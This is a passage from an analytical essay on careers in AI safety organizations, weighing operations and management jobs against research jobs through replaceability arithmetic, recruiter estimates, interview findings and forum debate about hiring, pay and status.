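If AI runs most experiments, an additional junior researcher will add less, which makes support roles look better by comparison. But AI can also do administrative work, though expense claims, scheduling and routine contracts are easier to delegate to it than hiring decisions. Zurek heard that people who run fellowships were very skeptical of letting AI judge applications, except to reject the most obvious mismatches.

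The people MATS Research interviewed said that senior engineers got more out of AI coding tools than junior engineers did, because the senior engineers could tell when the code was badly designed. An experienced head of operations should have the same advantage over a new assistant. AI may therefore remove many of the junior jobs where people learn to do senior ones, without easing the shortage of senior staff.

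AI's effect on the value of managers also depends on how large organizations become. AI makes every researcher more productive, including the one an organization might hire instead of a manager, so the comparison still depends on headcount. If five people with AI agents can do what used to take 20, a manager has to make each of them 20% more productive, rather than 5%, to match an additional researcher. If new funding takes an institute from 40 researchers to 80, the manager has to add only 1.25% to each one's output, down from 2.5%.

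## Whether someone else would do the job nearly as well

The replaceability objection to support roles is that an institute that cannot run without a head of operations may still lose very little when one applicant turns the job down, because it can hire the next person on its list.

A manager who makes it possible to employ eight researchers, each producing one unit of research a year, adds eight units a year if nobody else could supervise them. She adds one unit a year if the next-best candidate could have supported seven researchers.

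Research jobs also look less valuable under the same test. Suppose she could instead become a researcher and produce 1 unit a year, in a post where the next-best candidate would produce 0.7. She would add only 0.3 units. If she manages, her team produces 8 units and the other researcher produces 0.7, for a total of 8.7. If she does research, the team produces 7 units under the runner-up for the management job and she produces 1, for a total of 8. She therefore adds more by managing, even though her advantage over the next-best candidate is proportionally much larger in research. Research would be the better choice only if the runner-up's team could produce more than 7.7 units.

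These sums assume that the people she displaces do nothing useful elsewhere. But the runner-up might move to another organization that has money and good applicants but no manager, and support seven researchers there. Her decision to manage would then add 8 units after all, 1 at the first organization and 7 at the second. Similarly, if she took the research job and the researcher she displaced filled an otherwise empty post, her job would again be worth 1 unit. So replaceability matters little in a field with many empty posts, but a great deal where good candidates outnumber jobs, because there the runner-up either leaves the field or displaces someone else.

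Researchers who miss out on a job may find it easier than operations candidates to stay in AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a figure from MATS that 80% of the program's pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety, although MATS is prestigious and probably places people better than most programs do. By contrast, someone who matches senior operations people with AI safety organizations complained that many of these candidates came second in hiring rounds and that the employers never referred them elsewhere. A commenter replied that an employer shouldn't recommend a runner-up it had rejected as a poor cultural fit.

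### How far apart the top two candidates are

Recruiters who have compared the top two candidates tend to think the gap between them is large. Cait_Lion, the main recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism, was responding to a suggestion that the Centre would barely notice losing its first choice over salary. She could not remember a round in more than six years of hiring there in which the top two were indistinguishable. Her team guessed at the time that the top candidate might be twice as impactful as the second. In some rounds the gap was so large that the Centre hired nobody and the work didn't happen.

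The 2024 survey of effective altruism leaders suggests a smaller gap. One forum commenter compared what employers said they would pay to get their first choice with the salary for the job, and estimated that the top candidate was worth about 23% more than the runner-up on one set of answers and 46% more on the other. Individual answers for junior posts ranged from 5–10% to about 100%. The manager with eight researchers would add about 1.5 units if she were 23% better than the runner-up, 2.5 if she were 46% better, and 4 if she were twice as good.

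All of these estimates are probably too high. Interviews and work tests are noisy, so the person with the best score is usually a little lucky as well as good, and employers never see how the runner-up would have done. People already in the job are even less able to judge, since they have usually never met the runner-up.

Employers don't always hire exactly one person for a post. Another commenter had seen some leave a post empty when nobody met their standard, and others hire an extra person when two did. In the second case, an applicant who accepts the offer displaces nobody. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* suggests that people who are unsure about applying for or accepting a job talk to the hiring manager, who has seen the other applications and can at least estimate how replaceable they are. It also recommends applying outside effective altruism, for jobs that hundreds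 of like-minded people aren't already competing for.

### Wildeford and Rowe

Peter Wildeford and Abraham Rowe overlapped for several years at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, and came to different conclusions about support work. Wildeford started in research, was average or worse at it by his own account, and moved into management. He thinks he did much more good as a manager and that the move probably resulted in at least a dozen additional researchers. He argues that operations and management often do more good than research, especially at the margin, and that too many people who are obviously good at operations refuse to consider such work until they have clearly failed as researchers.

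Rowe was chief operating officer for four years, overseeing finance, human resources, fundraising and other non-research work while the organization grew from around ten staff to more than 100, counting staff of projects under its legal umbrella. 80,000 Hours hopes to find a very similar record in a senior candidate. Yet Rowe doubts that his operations work had much impact, because he thinks operations staff are relatively easy to hire. He suspects that the advice he gave other organizations mattered more.

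When a reader pointed out the contrast, Rowe said the two views weren't really opposites. Senior posts are probably harder to fill, so a person who is good at one might have more impact by taking it. By operations he meant back-office work such as finance, HR and law. He thought founding an organization, or running programs at one that doesn't do research, could do more good than many research jobs. He also agreed with Wildeford that more people should consider practical careers over research. But he would send more of them into earning to give, or taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary.

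Separating hard ops from management removes most of the disagreement. Wildeford's own example compares management with research he wasn't especially good at, so a talented researcher can learn very little from it. The remaining dispute is about back-office jobs, which Wildeford includes in his general claim and Rowe mostly doesn't. Rowe's view deserves more weight here because he has hired for many of these jobs. But Rowe also gave a reason to doubt both views. Wildeford hires mostly researchers and Rowe hires mostly operations staff, so each may think that the kind of candidate he keeps meeting is plentiful.

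Neither was talking specifically about AI safety. One commenter guessed that Rowe's view fits that field particularly well, because fewer people can do useful AI safety research than good operations work, and those who can do the operations work include people who care more about other causes but would happily take the job.

### Hundreds of applicants for an empty post

Kairos and Constellation, which run the Generator Residency for generalists, report the opposite. They say, based on their own experience and what other organizations have told them, that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Openings for other roles may attract hundreds of applicants, but only zero to five meet the core requirements of general competence, strong commitment to the mission and meaningful context.

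Requirements that look moderate one at a time can produce numbers like these. If 600 people apply, one in five meets each of the three requirements, and the three qualities are unrelated, only about five people will meet all of them. Without the context requirement, 24 would qualify, and the person hired would be much easier to replace.

A long list of applicants doesn't tell a candidate how replaceable she is. She may be competing with two or three people, or nobody, if she meets every requirement, but a capable manager with no AI safety context may be one of dozens, and the employer may hire none of them. Kairos and Constellation have an interest in claiming there is a shortage, since they train people to fill it. But they limit their claim to soft ops and other generalist work. For finance, law and HR, they say that experienced professionals without AI safety context are usually good enough,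 which is close to Rowe's view.

Two professionals who were trying to move into AI safety looked into the shortage in 2026. They first contacted about 20 organizations and published findings from seven interviews, two with the same person, and one written response. Most of these organizations worked on governance or fieldbuilding. They found that personal connections were the most reliable way into a support role, and that open hiring rounds often attracted few applicants, or applicants without enough context. Someone who matched candidates with employers said about half the roles they filled in a year were close to operations. Several interviewees thought there were plenty of motivated junior people and too few senior ones.

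One leader said that finding such people was not among their organization's main challenges. This small, established research organization had solved its most recent difficulty in operations by hiring someone through a referral. Where employers hire this way, if an applicant didn't take the job, it would go to the next person the employer knows, who may be much weaker than the best applicant the employer doesn't know. An organization with good contacts might fill every vacancy without learning that it had missed stronger candidates.

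The same pair then interviewed 18 experienced professionals who had moved or were trying to move into the field, and seven organization leaders and recruiters. One organization had received 670 applications for a single special projects job. A hiring manager said that at least 20 people per round immediately looked qualified to advance. Others said applicants had used AI to tailor their résumés so closely to the job that they couldn't discuss the experience listed. At one organization, people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone whose background was a less obvious match excelled. Partly for this reason, a round with 20 strong résumés can produce only two strong candidates.

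The interviewers disclosed their biases. They expected to find a gap, had originally planned to start a fellowship to fill it, and found most of the 18 professionals through responses to their first article, about how hard it was to enter the field. They also had not yet spoken to enough technical organizations when they published that article. The interviews are good evidence that some experienced people have great difficulty entering the field, but not that the field would do better if it hired them.

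Seven of the 18 felt they couldn't keep trying. If these were the people who came second in hiring rounds, runners-up for support roles often leave the field, and the larger totals in the manager example are too high. Five had instead put their energy into independent projects, and nobody has assessed the value of those projects.

### Is the context requirement justified?

Applicants have put this question to 80,000 Hours. The EA Forum post *80,000 Hours says we need more people* is about strong candidates who can't find jobs. In a February 2026 discussion under the post, Conor Barnes said that applicants with great credentials often aren't quite right for roles that require particular skills and a lot of context. A commenter replied that an employer with 300 good applicants will naturally pick whoever needs the least training, but shouldn't then say it needs more people. During the pandemic,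 technology companies that urgently needed staff hired people who weren't quite ready and trained them.

That comparison is a fair test of how much employers want to fill these jobs. Seven of the 18 professionals described AI safety employers as cautious, including some employers that would rather leave a post empty than risk the wrong hire. One senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. A reader who had worked in heavily regulated financial firms said that employers there accept occasional bad hires and worry more about leaving posts empty.

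Small organizations have reasons to be more careful about hiring people who don't know the field. A program manager who doesn't understand it may run an excellent workshop for the wrong people, and the chief executive may not notice until it is over. 80,000 Hours' career review makes a similar point about senior staff, who may have to stand in for the leaders on strategy. One commenter, who had run a small AI safety group, added that an employer who hires someone without context has to limit how far that person can be promoted. The job also works as an endorsement, so another organization may later hire the same person for something they can't do. The commenter accepted that this matters less for an accountant who will stay an accountant.

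Several people in the first set of interviews thought employers had the problem backward. They said a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while the judgment and outside relationships that senior jobs require take years to develop. One organization hired someone with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. This person learned the context within weeks and made the organization much more efficient.

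The commenter who had run the small group doubted that anyone could learn so quickly without a lot of individual mentoring, which organizations short of senior people can't easily provide. The commenter argued that people can easily memorize a summary of the field's main disagreements and mistake that for understanding them. The two sides may disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. Someone could well learn enough in a few weeks to negotiate with a university or rebuild a hiring process. Deciding which research agenda to drop takes longer to learn, and the interviewees disagreed about research managers.

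The person matching senior operations candidates with employers found that many asked for excellent knowledge of AI safety even in hard ops jobs, which don't seem to need it. Outsiders who do get hired may also have limited influence. *Senior EA ops roles*, a forum post in favor of hiring experienced people from other sectors, describes a hiring manager who more or less told a candidate that they would have no part in the biggest strategic decisions because they weren't technical. An organization that hires an experienced manager on those terms gets only some of the benefit, and may conclude that outsiders aren't worth much.

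*Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* reports that by early 2021, many effective altruism organizations had successfully hired operations staff from outside the movement, partly because few people inside it had spent years on the finances of small nonprofits. The post takes this as a reason to doubt that commitment to the movement is essential in operations. It also argues that commitment matters less as an organization grows, because each new employee has less effect on the culture. Its example is that a startup's first hire should believe in the product, while Goldman Sachs can employ people who are there for the money.

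This record is encouraging, but it is one person's impression, and nobody compared the outsiders with the insiders an organization might have hired instead. Some AI safety employers remember individual senior hires from outside who worked out badly. If size matters as the post suggests, organizations with 80 staff should be able to relax the requirement for many jobs, just when growth makes them need managers most.

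### Teaching researchers to manage

Employers could also avoid the problem by promoting people who already have context. An EA Forum discussion of the field's training programs compared two imaginary applicants for a senior management job. One had gone through MATS, worked as a researcher and become a research manager. The other had a business degree and had managed people at a technology company before discovering AI safety.

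The experienced hiring manager who thought he could teach management but not technical judgment chose the former researcher. He had trained researchers to manage before, and pointed out that managers at technology companies often have technical degrees. A mathematician who had worked in the British civil service agreed, saying that an organization can teach leadership by giving people honest feedback and gradually more responsibility, but can't give a reluctant adult years of mathematical training. The mathematician had once taught mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruism organization, and all of them dropped out.

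This is persuasive for jobs that involve choosing between technical projects, although few research managers need the kind of mathematics that those students could not do. Promoting researchers also has drawbacks besides the loss of their research. Interviewees described researchers who became managers out of a sense of duty and learned the job from courses and AI tools. At one organization, people without an operations background ran operations as if it were research, and others had to fix the results.

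The hiring manager said he didn't ask for much evidence of commitment, and had hired at least four people who looked less committed than either imaginary applicant. But he would probably have passed over two or three of them if the person reading their résumés hadn't understood what made them stand out. Some of the apparent shortage may come from employers who can't recognize good candidates with unfamiliar careers. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, said several people had called former officials too rigid for AI safety work, although people in her field constantly have to make decisions without enough information.

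### Higher pay and status

Employers could presumably attract better candidates by offering more money. Suppose an institute could hire an equally good head of operations by raising the salary by $40,000 a year. Someone who takes the job at the lower salary then saves the institute $40,000 a year, and she would do more good in a better-paid job if she could donate more than that. This is why Rowe prefers earning to give.

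This works best for jobs where money can buy what the employer needs. One forum commenter recalled that the early effective altruism movement assumed donors could pay other people to do most of the work, but found this much harder for jobs with a lot of autonomy and little effective oversight. The 2017 valuations suggest the same. Leaders put the median value of a junior hire at $250,000 over three years, about twice what the $40,000 raise would cost. An employer who believed that figure and still left the post empty must have lacked the money or doubted that the raise would attract the right person.

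Higher pay would probably help most in hard ops. *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* notes that graduates with these skills often go to companies such as McKinsey or Google, which offer more money and prestige. In soft ops, higher pay would also attract more applicants without context, and employers already struggle to sort through hundreds of applicants. It could also make commitment harder to judge, since some employers treat willingness to accept low pay as a sign of commitment. The Centre for Effective Altruism pays its operations staff no less than its other staff because it considers their work comparably valuable, but its recruiter still reports hiring rounds that end without a hire.

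Status might do more than money to attract people who already have context. Wildeford thinks effective altruists admire deep-thinking researchers more than people who get things done, which keeps some of them in research careers that don't suit them. A reader who had moved between effective altruism and technology startups said startups have the opposite attitude, treating ideas as easy to come by and execution as all that matters. Someone else in the discussion with Wildeford suggested that the difference in status may partly reflect how easily people can be replaced. Perhaps hundreds of people could be a very good nutritionist for the swimmer Michael Phelps, but only a handful could swim like him.

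More respect for operations wouldn't make everyone enjoy it. People in these jobs have said that they miss research, and much of the work is whatever the organization needs that week. If the campaign still drew more people into operations, the next-best candidate for each job would be stronger, so each additional recruit would add less. The advice to choose support work over research would therefore become weaker as more people followed it, most quickly in junior posts, where newcomers can qualify soonest.
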